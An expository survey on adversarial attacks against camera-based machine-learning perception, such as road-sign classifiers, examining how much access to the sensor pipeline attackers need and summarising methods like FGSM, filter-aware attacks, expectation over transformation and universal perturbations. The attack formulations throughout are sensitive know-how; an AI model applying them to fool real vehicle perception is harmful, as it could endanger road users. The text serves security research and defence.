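# Access to the sensor pipeline as an assumption in attacks on machine-learning inference, and how it can be relaxed

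## The data acquisition block and the question of access

Machine-learning systems that work in the physical world take their input from sensors. In a car that recognises road signs, for example, a trained model gives each new camera picture a label such as "stop" or "60 km/h". Using a trained model on new data is called inference. An adversary who wants a wrong label can change the model's input without altering the model.

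Research on such attacks began with spam filters, where the attacker writes the input. In 2004, researchers fooled these filters by rewording spam e-mails, according to *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020). Image recognition followed about a decade later. In its taxonomy of attacks, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) credits two groups with independently finding, in 2013, an effective way to compute small changes that mislead neural networks. Much of the work since then has also assumed direct access to the input. The researcher alters the pixels of an image file and passes the result to the model. An attacker does not have this access to the images from a camera in somebody else's car.

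*TrISec* (Khalid, Hanif and colleagues, 2018) states the difficulty as a research question: "How to relax the assumption of having access to the inference data acquisition block?" The data acquisition block is the sensor together with the electronics and software that turn its signal into data for later processing. Relaxing the assumption means replacing it with a weaker one, so the question is what an attacker can still do with less than full access to that block.

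### One frame, from the road to the model

*SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), a survey of security and privacy in machine learning, divides the route of the data into four steps, with road signs as an example. A sensor collects the input, software processes it, the model produces an output, and something acts on the output (the car stops). The attacks in question take place in the first two steps.

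When a car's camera captures a stop sign, light from the sign passes through the camera's protective cover, if there is one, and the lens before the sensor turns it into numbers. Anyone on the road can alter the sign's surface or the light that reaches it. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) assumes an attacker who gets to the car while it is parked or in for service and leaves one or a few scratches on the cover or the lens. In signal injection, an attacker aims light, sound or electromagnetic waves at the sensor to make it report something that is not there.

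An image signal processor, often a dedicated piece of hardware, converts the raw numbers into a usable picture. Khalid and colleagues do not say exactly where the data acquisition block ends, but the output of this processor is a natural place. *FAdeML* (Khalid, Hanif and colleagues, 2018), a second paper from the same group, describes two further stages. These are a noise filter, which averages neighbouring pixels in the paper's experiments, and an input buffer, the memory that holds the picture for the model. An intruder inside the machine could swap the numbers before or after the filter, and what the attacker gains depends on the position.

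In some systems, data passes through more steps between the sensor and the model. *ANNIE* (2025), a study of attacks on robots, notes that most robots lack the computing power to run their own models, so they send their images to cloud servers. It treats capture, storage and upload as separate points of attack. A manipulated memory controller could alter pixels in storage, and the upload often crosses a public Wi-Fi network. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, lists an attack that intercepts the camera's data before the operating system handles it. Defences can add steps too. *REVIVE* (2026) proposes a module that repairs images from a dirty or blocked lens after capture and calibration but before they reach the object detector.

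A car may also merge the picture with data from other sensors on the way. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that the stage at which this happens affects security. If the system merges the streams before checking each one separately, a change to the camera's data can spread into the representation that all later steps share.

### Adversarial examples, digital and physical

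Serban and colleagues give the usual formal definition. Let $f$ be the classifier and $x$ a clean image that it labels correctly. An adversarial example is an image $x'$ that solves

$$\min_{x'} \|x' - x\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = \hat{y},$$

where $\hat{y}$ is some other label. The difference $\delta = x' - x$ is the perturbation, and $p$ settles how to measure its size. With $p = 0$ the size is the number of changed pixels, with $p = 2$ it is the ordinary Euclidean distance, and with $p = \infty$ it is the largest change to any one pixel.

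The term "adversarial example" has a looser meaning in practice than in the formula. NIST applies it to a road sign altered with black and white stickers, even though the stickers are neither minimal nor hidden. The wider sense is more useful here, so an adversarial example means an input that someone has deliberately changed to make the model get it wrong.

A digital attack changes the recorded data, while a physical attack changes the scene, the lens or the signal that reaches the sensor and leaves the recording to the system itself. Papernot and colleagues draw nearly the same distinction between direct and indirect manipulation of the model's input, and add that indirect manipulation is harder because the change has to survive every processing stage before the model. "Physical" refers to what the attacker alters and is a poor guide to what the attacker has to touch. Opening a camera housing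 to splice into the cable is a digital attack, for example, while smearing mud on the lens is a physical one.

*Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) states that digital attacks assume the attacker can modify the model's input, and that this is difficult in the real world. It also describes digital attacks as the basis for physical attacks, which is a fair reason to keep studying them.

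### What the word "access" covers

A digital attack feeds the model $x + \delta$, and that short expression takes four separate abilities for granted.

The attacker needs read access to $x$, the frame that the camera has just recorded, to compute a perturbation $\delta$ that suits it. Making the input exactly $x + \delta$ also requires write access, the ability to set the recorded values directly. The attacker needs control over timing as well, to change the right frame before the model reads it. A camera that records 30 frames a second allows about 33 milliseconds for this. Finally, the model has to receive $x + \delta$ unaltered. If a filter or an image processor $g$ comes in between, the model receives $g(x + \delta)$, and the attacker needs to know what $g$ does.

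These abilities come apart easily. The table runs through some people who might want a traffic-sign camera to fail.

| What the attacker does | Sees the current frame | Sets exact values | Controls the timing | Knows the later processing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Puts a sticker on the sign | No | No | No, it is there in every frame | Perhaps, after buying the same camera |
| Shines a lamp at the sign | No | No | Coarsely, with the switch | Perhaps, after buying the same camera |
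| Scratches the lens of the parked car | No | No | No | Perhaps, after buying the same camera |
| Listens on the link that carries the frames | Yes | No | No | Not from listening alone |
| Runs code between camera and model | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the code is fast enough | Not automatically |

Published threat models, which state what an attacker wants, knows and can do, cover several of these rows. The attacker in *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* knows the camera's approximate focal length, aperture and sensor size, but the scratch, once made, has to work over a whole sequence of frames without adjustment. *REVIVE* assumes an attacker who can cover or dirty one lens but cannot alter stored frames, the vehicle's software or its other sensors. *Fast Object Removal Attacks on Safety-Critical Video-based Perception Systems* (2026) assumes the most access of the three, giving the attacker unauthorised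 access to the device or to the video stream before it reaches the perception module. The attack runs its own object detector on each frame to find the target, then alters the frame. Any detector fast enough for real time will do. The attack therefore depends on read access, write access and timing.

The fourth ability is easy to overlook when an attacker already has the model. *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021) describes perturbations that target one camera's image processor or optics and leave other cameras unaffected, even though all of them feed the same classifier. The image processors were closed hardware, so the researchers trained a stand-in network to imitate them. In more than 90% of trials, the classifier gave the wrong label that the attacker had chosen. Whether an attack works can therefore depend on which camera supplies the images, even when the attacker knows the classifier.

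Standard taxonomies are coarser than this. NIST lists six attacker capabilities, and one of them, "testing data control", covers any perturbation of the data that a deployed model receives. Its account of evasion attacks includes both changed pixels and stickers on road signs. Gupta and Passerone separate physical, remote and privileged access, and they do not assume that one attacker has all three. Their categories are more useful here, although they describe the attacker's position more than what the attacker can do to a given frame.

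### Knowing the model is a separate matter

The terms white-box and black-box cause much of the confusion about access, because they also describe how strong an attacker is but refer to knowledge of the model. In NIST's definitions, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data and the model's architecture. A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge of the system and can at most send the model queries and read its answers. Gray-box attackers fall between the two. According to NIST, the white-box case is worth studying despite its very strong assumptions because it tests a system against the worst adversary it could face.

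The terms "white-box" and "black-box" describe what the attacker knows about the model, not whether the attacker can reach its input. Papernot and colleagues record knowledge of the model and access to its input in separate columns when they classify the attacks known in 2016, and the entry "through pipeline only" appears for both white-box and black-box attacks. One of the white-box attacks used printed spectacle frames to mislead a face recognition model. The black-box attack used printed pictures to mislead a phone app, whose model differed from the one on which the researchers had designed the pictures. This is a transfer attack, in which the attacker works on a substitute model and relies on the target making the same mistake.

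So an attacker may know every weight in a network and still be unable to change the pixels it receives. Papernot and colleagues note that companies compress models and ship them on smartphones, where reverse engineering may recover their internals. Similarly, someone could buy a car and extract its sign classifier, but that would not give them access to the camera frames in anyone else's car.

The reverse combination, access to sensor data without access to the model's internals, is common in research. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes its setting as black-box because the attacker needs neither the model's parameters nor its gradients. Yet the attacker manipulates the camera or radar observation before the system processes it. In the paper, the altered image is $\tilde{I}_t = \mathcal{A}_c(I_t; \lambda_c)$, a function of the camera's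 observation at time $t$. An attacker who applies this function literally to recorded data needs read and write access to that data, which the term "black-box" does not indicate.

An attacker who sends pictures to an online copy of a model controls only the inputs in their own session. This helps them design a perturbation but gives them no control over the frame that the victim's camera is about to record. Serban and colleagues note that the system a black-box attacker queries includes any preprocessing of the raw input, so the answers may carry some information about the filter as well as the model.

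### Where the question came from, and what became of it

Khalid and colleagues reach their question in *TrISec* by elimination. They name the weak points of the inference stage as the data acquisition block, the communication channels and side channels (unintended leaks such as power consumption). They argue that remote cyber-attacks and side-channel attacks require a lot of computation and are used less by attackers. Anyone designing an attack on inference data must then resolve the question of access and find a way to generate a perturbation that nobody notices.

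The paper takes up only the second. It reviews two well-known digital attacks and criticises them for needing sample images from the dataset and for leaving perceptibility out of the optimisation. Its own method starts from the trained network, works backwards from the desired label to the change in the input that produces it, and then shrinks that change until two measures of image similarity pass set limits. The attacker knows all the network's parameters but cannot modify them, and has no access to the training data. The paper does not explain how the attacker gets access to the input. Doing without the training data relaxes the assumption about what the attacker knows, but the method still computes $x + \delta$ for a given $x$ and feeds it to the network.

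Two other papers by the group from the same year are more specific about where the attacker gains access. *Security for Machine Learning-based Systems* (Khalid, Hanif and colleagues, 2018) assumes that the attacker has the images "right after the camera". It also lists the security of data acquisition during inference as an open challenge for defenders. *FAdeML* distinguishes three threat models. In the first, the attacker can alter the picture after the noise filter, which Khalid and colleagues concede takes hardware manipulation and is "practically difficult". In the second, the attacker has access to neither the filter's output nor the input buffer and manipulates the data before acquisition. In the third, the attacker can write to the acquired data but cannot reach the filter.

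The second of these is the relaxed assumption that *TrISec* called for. *FAdeML*, however, evaluates it together with the third, on the same image files. The experimental set-up consists of a network, filters, a dataset of German traffic signs and a choice of attacks, with no camera or printed sign. The results concern how a filter affects a perturbation already written into the data, and they leave open whether a change to the scene would have produced that perturbation.

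Eight years later, researchers still assume that the attacker has write access, and sometimes they argue for it. *Fast Object Removal Attacks on Safety-Critical Video-based Perception Systems* defends the assumption on the grounds that many edge devices (small computers that process data near the sensor) are now installed in fixed places, where they are exposed to unauthorised access. This is an empirical claim about particular equipment, which researchers could check. Serban and colleagues had asked for something like this when they warned that a threat model defines a hypothetical attacker, who may bear no relation to real ones.

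## Digital experiments that alter the recorded image

### Why researchers assume write access

Researchers who study attacks usually have their own copies of the dataset and the model, so they start with write access, and working without it takes extra effort. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) compares how models are developed with how companies run them. In research, the data is mostly a fixed collection of files and the whole process runs on one computer, whereas a deployed system takes in live data and usually runs on a cluster. In the research setting, a short script can add a perturbation to a thousand images, and anyone with the same files can reproduce the results. A test with a real sign needs a camera and a road, and the photographs differ each time.

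Another reason to start from the finished picture is that researchers don't have to compute gradients through camera hardware. Many attacks need the gradient of the model's error, which describes how the error would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. Researchers can compute this gradient exactly for a neural network, using the same calculation that trains it, but not for camera hardware. *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* used a stand-in for a camera's image processor. The first version produced pictures that looked like the processor's own, but attacks computed on it often failed on the hardware, so the researchers had to retrain it on images that already contained perturbations.

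Researchers also defend the assumption as a test of the worst case. In *FAdeML*, Khalid and colleagues call it good practice to assume a strong attacker, though they think it better to test a system under several assumptions about what the attacker can do. The worst-case argument is reasonable, but only for changes of the size tested. A model that withstands every possible change of a given size also withstands the changes of that size that a physical attacker could produce. However, digital attacks usually keep the perturbation too small to notice, whereas a sticker can turn white pixels black, so a model that passes the digital test may still fail against the sticker.

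### Systems whose input the attacker supplies

Write access is a realistic assumption for some systems because the attacker supplies the file. Malware scanners are one example, since whoever writes a malicious program decides what is in it. Upload services are another, and *How stealthy is stealthy?* (Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) points to commercial image-recognition services that accept pictures from the public and return confidence scores. Software that detects AI-generated images is also in this group, because whoever wants to pass off a fake as a photograph prepares the file. Attackers who supply an image can see it, set every value in it and take as long as they like.

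Attackers who alter an image file may still not know what happens to it after they send it. Websites compress and resize pictures, as *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) points out. Its experiments applied JPEG compression and blur to altered AI-generated images before passing them to three detectors, which still generally misclassified the images.

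Panebianco and colleagues found much more damage from compression. They used four attacks to make a model label pictures of cats as dogs, then saved the altered pictures as JPEG files. They counted a picture as surviving if the model's confidence in "dog" fell by less than 0.05. By this strict criterion, between 1.3% and 18.7% survived, depending on the attack. When they allowed a fall of up to 0.3, 89% of the pictures from their own attack, which makes coarser changes, survived, compared with between 4% and 27% for the other three. They ran the target model themselves as a substitute for a remote service.

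*MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026) describes a perturbation that people can add to their own photographs, meant to stop others from using them to train a deepfake generator. At a JPEG quality setting of 50, 56.5% of the energy in the finest detail survived compression, compared with at least 95% in the coarsest patterns. The method therefore concentrates the perturbation in coarser patterns.

### The fast gradient sign method

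The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, is the simplest of the common digital attacks. Mukta, Sanjida and colleagues (2026), in *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems*, write it as

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

Here $x$ is the recorded image, $y$ its correct label and $\theta$ the model's trained parameters. The loss $L$ grows as the model's answer moves away from $y$. Each entry of the gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives how fast the loss changes as one value in the image increases. The sign function replaces each entry with $+1$ or $-1$ (or 0 where the gradient is zero), so each value in the image moves by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that increases the loss. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label puts that label in place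 of $y$ and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

The attacker needs read and write access to the recorded image $x$, and also needs the model's parameters $\theta$ to compute the gradient. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and the small effects of changing each one add up to a larger change in the loss.

The changes can be extremely small. Mukta and colleagues scaled their images to run from −1 to 1 and set $\varepsilon$ to 0.001, about an eighth of one brightness step in an 8-bit image and too small for an 8-bit file to store exactly. The attack still changed the label for at least 90% of the images on each of the three networks they tested.

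The 2018 experiments used two other methods. L-BFGS, named after the optimisation algorithm it uses, searches slowly for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The basic iterative method (BIM) takes many small gradient steps and clips the pixel values after each one to prevent large changes. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which many later studies use, works similarly.

### Two attacks on traffic signs

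In *Security for Machine Learning-based Systems*, Khalid and colleagues demonstrated the L-BFGS and FGSM attacks, assuming that the attacker can access images "right after the camera". They trained VGGNet, an image-recognition network, on a public dataset of German traffic signs and took both attacks from an open-source library. Each attack made the network classify a stop sign as a 60 km/h sign. For FGSM they set $\varepsilon$ to 0.007, which is less than two brightness steps if pixel values run from 0 to 1. They say the step follows the sign of the gradient, but their printed formula omits the sign function. Without it, $\varepsilon$ would not limit the change to each pixel.

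The demonstration shows that the trained network is vulnerable. The experiment edits dataset images on a computer, and "right after the camera" describes where an attacker would have to be to make such edits. The demonstration includes examples of altered signs but no success rate over a larger set.

*TrISec*, the method that works backwards from the desired label, uses the same network and dataset. Khalid and colleagues begin with the probabilities that the network should output for the wrong label, and measure the distance from its actual output as

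$$C = \sum_j (a_j - y_j)^2,$$

where $a_j$ is the probability that the network gives to label $j$ and $y_j$ is the probability that the attacker wants. The method traces this cost backwards through the network to the image and adjusts the perturbation $\delta$ until $C$ falls below a set limit.

The method then compares the altered picture with the original using two measures. The correlation coefficient measures how closely the pixel values of the two pictures rise and fall together. The structural similarity index compares local patterns, so it can reveal noise concentrated in one place. Both equal 1 for identical pictures. If either is too low, the method multiplies $\delta$ by one minus that value. It repeats these corrections and the search for the wrong label until the picture meets all the limits, which were 0.95 for correlation and 0.99 for structural similarity.

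The network already gave the wrong label after the first iteration, but the noise was clearly visible, with a correlation of 0.901 and a structural similarity of 0.813. In one example, the correlation had passed its limit by iteration 25,000 but the noise was still visible, which is why Khalid and colleagues argue for using two measures. By the end, the correlation was about 1, the structural similarity was 0.999, and the network misread the stop sign with almost 95% confidence.

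The comparison with FGSM is less convincing, because FGSM's poor similarity scores have much to do with the noise strength Khalid and colleagues started from. At full strength, FGSM produced a correlation of 0.72 and a structural similarity of only 0.29, but the attack still succeeded when they scaled the noise down to a hundredth, and failed only at a thousandth.

An attacker could not run 25,000 iterations between two camera frames. The 33 milliseconds available would leave about 1.3 microseconds for each iteration, far too little to run a network of this kind forwards and backwards. On a road, the attacker would therefore have to prepare the perturbation in advance, for a picture that the camera has not yet taken. This is a serious obstacle, though not for someone who uploads a file.

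### What happens when a filter comes first

*FAdeML* examines whether such perturbations survive a noise filter between the camera and the network. In its three threat models, the attacker acts after the filter (I), before acquisition (II), or between acquisition and the filter (III).

The experiment again used VGGNet and the German traffic signs, with L-BFGS, FGSM and BIM as the attacks. Khalid and colleagues tried to produce five specific errors: a stop sign read as 60 km/h, 30 km/h as 80 km/h, a left turn as a right turn, a right turn as a left turn, and no entry as 60 km/h. They used two kinds of averaging filter. One averaged over 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 neighbouring pixels, and the other over a radius of 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5.

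Without a filter, all three attacks produced all five errors. When Khalid and colleagues passed the same altered pictures through the filters, the network classified them correctly again, although with less confidence than for clean pictures. Averaging reduces the abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, and these perturbations depend on those differences. BIM was the hardest attack to undo and needed fairly strong smoothing.

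The researchers also measured how often the correct label was among the network's five most probable answers. This accuracy rose as smoothing increased to 32 neighbours, or a radius of 3 or 4, and then fell because the filter began to remove the features that distinguish one sign from another. This measure is lenient for a car, which has to act on a single answer.

Khalid and colleagues then designed an attack that accounts for the filter. It creates a perturbation in the usual way, filters the altered picture, and compares the network's five highest probabilities with those for the unfiltered version. It uses the difference to adjust the perturbation and repeats the process. The network again gave the wrong labels, with slightly lower confidence than before.

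This experiment is good evidence about Threat Model III. An attacker who can write to the data before a known filter should include the filter in the calculation. The experiment computed $g(x + \delta)$, where $g$ is the filter. Under Threat Model II, the network would receive $g(c(s'))$, where $c$ is everything the camera does and $s'$ is a scene the attacker has altered. To get the same result from the road, an attacker would need a scene that the camera records as exactly $x + \delta$, but distance, angle and light change between frames.

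Pixel-by-pixel perturbations of this kind can sometimes work as physical attacks. By 2016, researchers had misled a classifier with photographs of printed adversarial images. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (2025) calls such physical attacks infeasible, which is too strong as a general rule, but the difficulty of carrying them out physically explains why Threat Models II and III need separate experiments.

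### From an averaging filter to a camera

An averaging filter is also much simpler than the processing in a real camera. In the vehicle cameras described by Kühr et al. (2024), the sensor chip may correct faulty pixels, reduce noise, compensate for flickering LED lights and crop the picture before sending it on. A separate processor then fills in the missing colours (each point on the sensor usually records only one), reduces noise again and adjusts colour and brightness. Kühr et al. found little security research on this processing.

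Some researchers have treated camera processing as a defence. In *All You Need is RAW*, Zhang, Dong and Heide (2021) convert a suspicious picture back into an estimate of the raw sensor data, then process it again with a learned imitation of a camera to remove the perturbation. *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines*, which Heide co-wrote the same year, gives reason for caution because camera processing can also create or amplify a perturbation.

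The second paper includes one of the few measurements on real image processors. The researchers photographed pictures on a monitor, added perturbations to the raw data and ran the result through two commercial processors. When they designed the perturbation for the processor being used, the network gave the label they wanted in about 94% of cases. When they ran the same altered data through a different processor, real or simulated, the network misclassified only 15% to 40% of the images, even though any wrong label counted as a success.

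A year later, Li and Chen (2022) wrote in *Adversarial RAW* that no attack yet accounted for both the camera's processing and the later preparation of the image for the model. Their attack alters raw data so that the finished picture shows something entirely different once the system scales it to a particular size.

Researchers now often include a simulated camera in the design of an attack. *ISPCloak* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses one to disguise AI-generated pictures as photographs. It first suppresses traces of the image generator, then converts the picture into simulated raw data, adds noise like that of a real sensor, and processes the data back into a normal picture. This takes tens of milliseconds and needs no gradients from the detector. The attack is digital by the definition used here, since the attacker edits a file without using a camera. Zhao and colleagues call it physical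 because it imitates the physics of a sensor.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer experiments with blur and compression agree only in part with *FAdeML*. *MissClick* (2026) describes attacks on models that receive a screenshot and output where to click. Blur and JPEG compression cut the attacks' success rate from about 75% to below 21% on one model, and from 73% to below 17% on another. The attacker did not know about the processing in either case.

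Mukta and colleagues found much less protection. They tested six kinds of processing against FGSM, also with an attacker who was unaware of the processing. Reducing the number of brightness levels worked best on ResNet50, an older and larger network, where it restored the correct label for 52% of the altered images. On MobileNetV2, a small network for cheap devices, the best figure was 26%, and it fell below 9% for stronger perturbations. On EfficientNetB0, another compact network, no method reached 1%. This last result may be partly an artefact. The network's internal rescaling distorted the scores in the image-quality comparison, so Mukta and colleagues had to leave it out, and a scaling problem could have affected the labels too. Even without the EfficientNetB0 result, smoothing clearly does not undo FGSM on every network.

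Results vary even more when the attacker knows about the processing. *Keep It Real* (2025) recounts how one group recommended JPEG compression as a defence and another then bypassed it entirely by writing a version of JPEG that gradients can pass through. *DRIFT* (2026) attacks robot-control models by adding an optimised patch to their view. JPEG compression at quality 50 reduced the attack's success rate to 2%, and including the compression in the attack's calculations restored it only partly, to 28.7%.

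*Dithering Defense* (2026) comes close to a counterexample to *FAdeML*. With blur as the defence, a model correctly classified 69.7% of attacked images when the attacker ignored the blur and 67.4% when the attacker allowed for it. This makes it unsafe to assume from the 2018 result that an informed attacker recovers all the effectiveness lost to a defence. However, the studies use different models and attacks, so they do not settle how much such an attacker can generally recover.

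An attacker may not need to know exactly how the target processes images. *CAA Toward Camouflaged and Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2026) trains a network to generate perturbations under many scaling and compression settings, because the attacker does not know which ones the target uses. On models built to resist attacks, the average success rate after processing reached 96.3%, although the attacker still has to supply the image file.

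The order of the steps also matters. In *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (2026), ResNet-50 classified 80.1% of clean images correctly and 52.5% after FGSM. When the attacker applied FGSM to images that were already compressed, accuracy dropped to 32.6%. Much of the difference comes from the compression, which on its own lowered accuracy to 66.3%. FGSM then lowered it by about 34 percentage points, compared with 28 on the uncompressed images. PGD lowered accuracy by 70 points on the uncompressed images and by only 65 on the compressed ones, although accuracy on the compressed images fell to 1%.

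## What an attacker loses without direct access, in theory

An attacker without write access has to act through the sign, the lens or the sensor and accept whatever pixel values the camera produces. How much the attacker loses depends on where the change enters the pipeline and what happens to it afterwards.

### The model's input as an equation

Let $s$ stand for the scene and $v$ for the viewing conditions, such as distance, angle and light. The lens $\ell$ forms an image on the sensor. The camera's electronics $c$ turn this image, together with some noise $n$, into a recorded picture. Later processing $g$, such as a noise filter, prepares the picture for the model, which receives

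$$z = g\big(c(\ell(s, v),\; n + a) + \delta\big).$$

Here $a$ is a signal that an attacker injects into the sensor, and $\delta$ is a perturbation written into the recorded data. Both are zero if nobody interferes.

| Route | What the attacker changes | What acts on the change before the model | What the attacker has to guess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scene | $s$ becomes $s'$ | Lens, electronics, later processing | Viewing conditions and noise |
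| Lens | $\ell$ becomes $\ell'$ | Electronics, later processing | Scene, viewing conditions and noise |
| Sensor signal | $a$ | Electronics, later processing | Noise and the exact image on the sensor |
| Recorded data | $\delta$ | Later processing | Nothing about the frame, given read access |

Light aimed at a camera enters with the image rather than with the noise, but the attacker still has to guess much the same things.

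A sticker on a sign also changes the recorded picture, by $\delta = c(\ell(s', v), n) - c(\ell(s, v), n)$. Because $\delta$ depends on $v$ and $n$, the same sticker produces a different $\delta$ in every frame. Many values of $\delta$ are also impossible to produce, because the sticker cannot alter the sky around the sign, no printer can produce every colour, and the lens blurs the finest detail.

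### An example with 100 pixels

A simple example shows how much the loss of exact control can matter. Suppose a model's score is a weighted sum of 100 pixels. The pixels form 50 neighbouring pairs, with a weight of +3 on the first pixel and −1 on the second. The attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.02, and the decision flips if the score rises by 1.5.

An attacker with write access raises the first pixel of each pair by 0.02 and lowers the second by 0.02. Each pair then adds $3 \times 0.02 + 1 \times 0.02 = 0.08$ to the score, so the 50 pairs add 4, well over the 1.5 needed.

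Suppose a filter replaces both pixels in each pair with their average. The changes of +0.02 and −0.02 cancel, so the score does not change. Khalid and colleagues similarly observed that averaging filters removed perturbations designed without accounting for them. An attacker who knows about the filter can instead raise both pixels by 0.02. The average then rises by 0.02, each pair adds $(3 - 1) \times 0.02 = 0.04$, and the total is 2, which is half the original effect but still enough to flip the decision.

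Position matters too. If the camera moves slightly, a printed pattern may land one pixel to the right of where the attacker intended.

| Change to each pair | Arrives as intended | Pairs averaged | Lands one pixel to the right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +0.02 and −0.02 | +4 | 0 | −3.94 |
| +0.02 and +0.02 | +2 | +2 | +1.94 |

The alternating pattern is the best choice for an attacker who controls every pixel, but if it shifts by one pixel, it lowers the score instead of raising it. The uniform change flips the decision in all three cases. If the decision needed a rise of 3, however, neither the uniform change nor any other change within the limit of 0.02 could achieve it after passing through the filter. The attacker would have to change the pixels by 0.03, which is easier to notice.

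### Success averaged over many conditions

Attackers who cannot control the viewing conditions can design a perturbation that works across a range of them. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) introduced the standard method, expectation over transformation, in response to earlier tests in which ordinary digital perturbations often stopped working after small changes in viewpoint.

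The method treats everything between the attacker's design and the model as a random transformation $t$. The attacker picks a distribution $T$ of transformations, covering for example the angles, distances and lighting that the camera is likely to meet. If $x$ is the original design, $x'$ the altered one and $\hat{y}$ the label that the attacker wants, the method looks for

$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log P(\hat{y} \mid t(x'))\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[d(t(x'), t(x))\big] < \varepsilon.$$

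The first expression is the average log-probability that the model gives to $\hat{y}$ over all the transformations. The second limits the average visible difference $d$ between the altered and original versions, measured after the transformation because what matters is how the object looks to the camera. For a pattern on a three-dimensional object, $x'$ is the flat pattern and $t(x')$ is a picture of the object with that pattern on it.

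In practice, Athalye and colleagues replaced the hard limit with a penalty and maximised

$$\mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log P(\hat{y} \mid t(x')) - \lambda\, d(t(x'), t(x))\big],$$

where a larger $\lambda$ gives a less visible change. They measured $d$ in a colour space in which equal distances look roughly equal to people. At each step, the method draws some random transformations, calculates how the result would change with each part of the design, and adjusts the design accordingly. This requires gradients through the transformation as well as the network. For objects, each pixel in a simple rendered picture is a weighted sum of points in the pattern plus a constant, so the gradient is easy to compute.

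The 100-pixel model shows why the logarithm matters. Suppose the camera averages the pairs in half of all frames. Both designs in the table then raise the score by 2 on average, but the alternating pattern flips the decision in only half the frames, while the uniform change flips it in all. If the probability follows the usual S-shaped (logistic) curve, its logarithm falls steeply when an attack fails and gains little when an attack succeeds by a wide margin. The method would therefore choose the uniform change.

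Athalye and colleagues chose a wrong label at random, then measured success as the share of transformations under which the model gave that label. They altered 1,000 flat images and tested each one under 1,000 random combinations of scaling, rotation, brightness change, noise and shift. The average success rate was 96.4%. For 200 patterns on computer-rendered objects, seen from any angle, the average was 83.4%. Success varied widely between these patterns, with a standard deviation of almost 22 percentage points.

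The researchers ran these tests in simulation, drawing the test conditions from the same distribution they had used for the design. The method gives no guarantee outside that distribution. Their model of the printer and camera was crude, but it was good enough for the altered objects they later printed. An attacker may also be able to limit the range of conditions by choosing the place, since drivers on a narrow road all approach a sign from nearly the same direction.

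A perturbation that has to work under more conditions generally has to be larger. Athalye and colleagues give the example that a perturbation can be smaller if it only has to survive rotation than if it also has to survive shifting and rescaling. The average change per pixel was about a hundred times larger for the rendered objects than for the flat images, although the two tests also differed in other ways. If the range of conditions is too wide, the attack becomes impossible. For example, no perturbation can survive a transformation that replaces every pixel with a random value.

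Expectation over transformation removes the need to set exact values, but the attacker still needs the model's gradients or a good substitute for them. Success also becomes an average over views. A pattern that works in 83% of views may fail in the one that matters, whereas an attacker with exact control can aim to alter that particular frame. The average does not show whether the failures are scattered or all occur at close range, which makes a big difference if a car acts only after several frames agree.

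The same calculation can include later processing. A defender might resize or shift each picture at random so that the attacker cannot predict $g$. Athalye and colleagues point out that the attacker can add these random changes to $T$, which makes such defences insecure.

### One perturbation for every frame

A universal perturbation is one fixed change that works on many images, so the attacker needs neither read access to the current frame nor time to compute a new change for it. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single change $u$ such that

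$$\|u\|_p \le \xi \quad \text{and} \quad \Pr_{x \sim \mu}\big(f(x + u) \ne f(x)\big) \ge 1 - \eta.$$

The first condition limits the size of the change. The second requires the label to change with probability at least $1 - \eta$ for an image drawn from a distribution $\mu$, such as that of ordinary photographs.

Their algorithm starts with a perturbation $u$ of zero and goes through a set of sample images. Whenever $u$ fails to change an image's label, the algorithm finds the smallest addition that would change the label, adds it to $u$, and scales or clips the result if it exceeds the limit. It repeats this until $u$ changes the labels of enough of the images.

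In a linear model, a perturbation changes the score by the same amount whatever the picture shows. The alternating pattern in the 100-pixel example always raises it by 4. In a neural network, the effect depends on the image, so it was not obvious that one small perturbation could work on most images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attribute the success of their perturbations to similarities in the shape of the boundary between labels around different images.

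"Universal Adversarial Perturbations" computed a single perturbation for each of six networks from 10,000 images and tested it on 50,000 others. No pixel changed by more than 10, compared with a typical maximum pixel value of about 250. The perturbations changed between 77.8% and 93.7% of the labels, depending on the network. For GoogLeNet, a perturbation computed from only 500 images still changed more than 30%. The attacker therefore needs images of the right general kind, but can get them from any source.

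An attacker who cannot see the frame also has less control over the result. These perturbations count as successful if the label changes at all. On GoogLeNet, they mostly pushed images towards a few dominant labels that the algorithm found automatically. An attacker who wants a stop sign read as "60 km/h" needs to control which label the model outputs.

A defender can also collect examples of a fixed perturbation and train the model on them. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did this with ten perturbations, the success rate of a newly computed perturbation fell from 93.7% to 76.2%. The defence helped only a little, but the attacker had to compute a new perturbation to reach even 76.2%.

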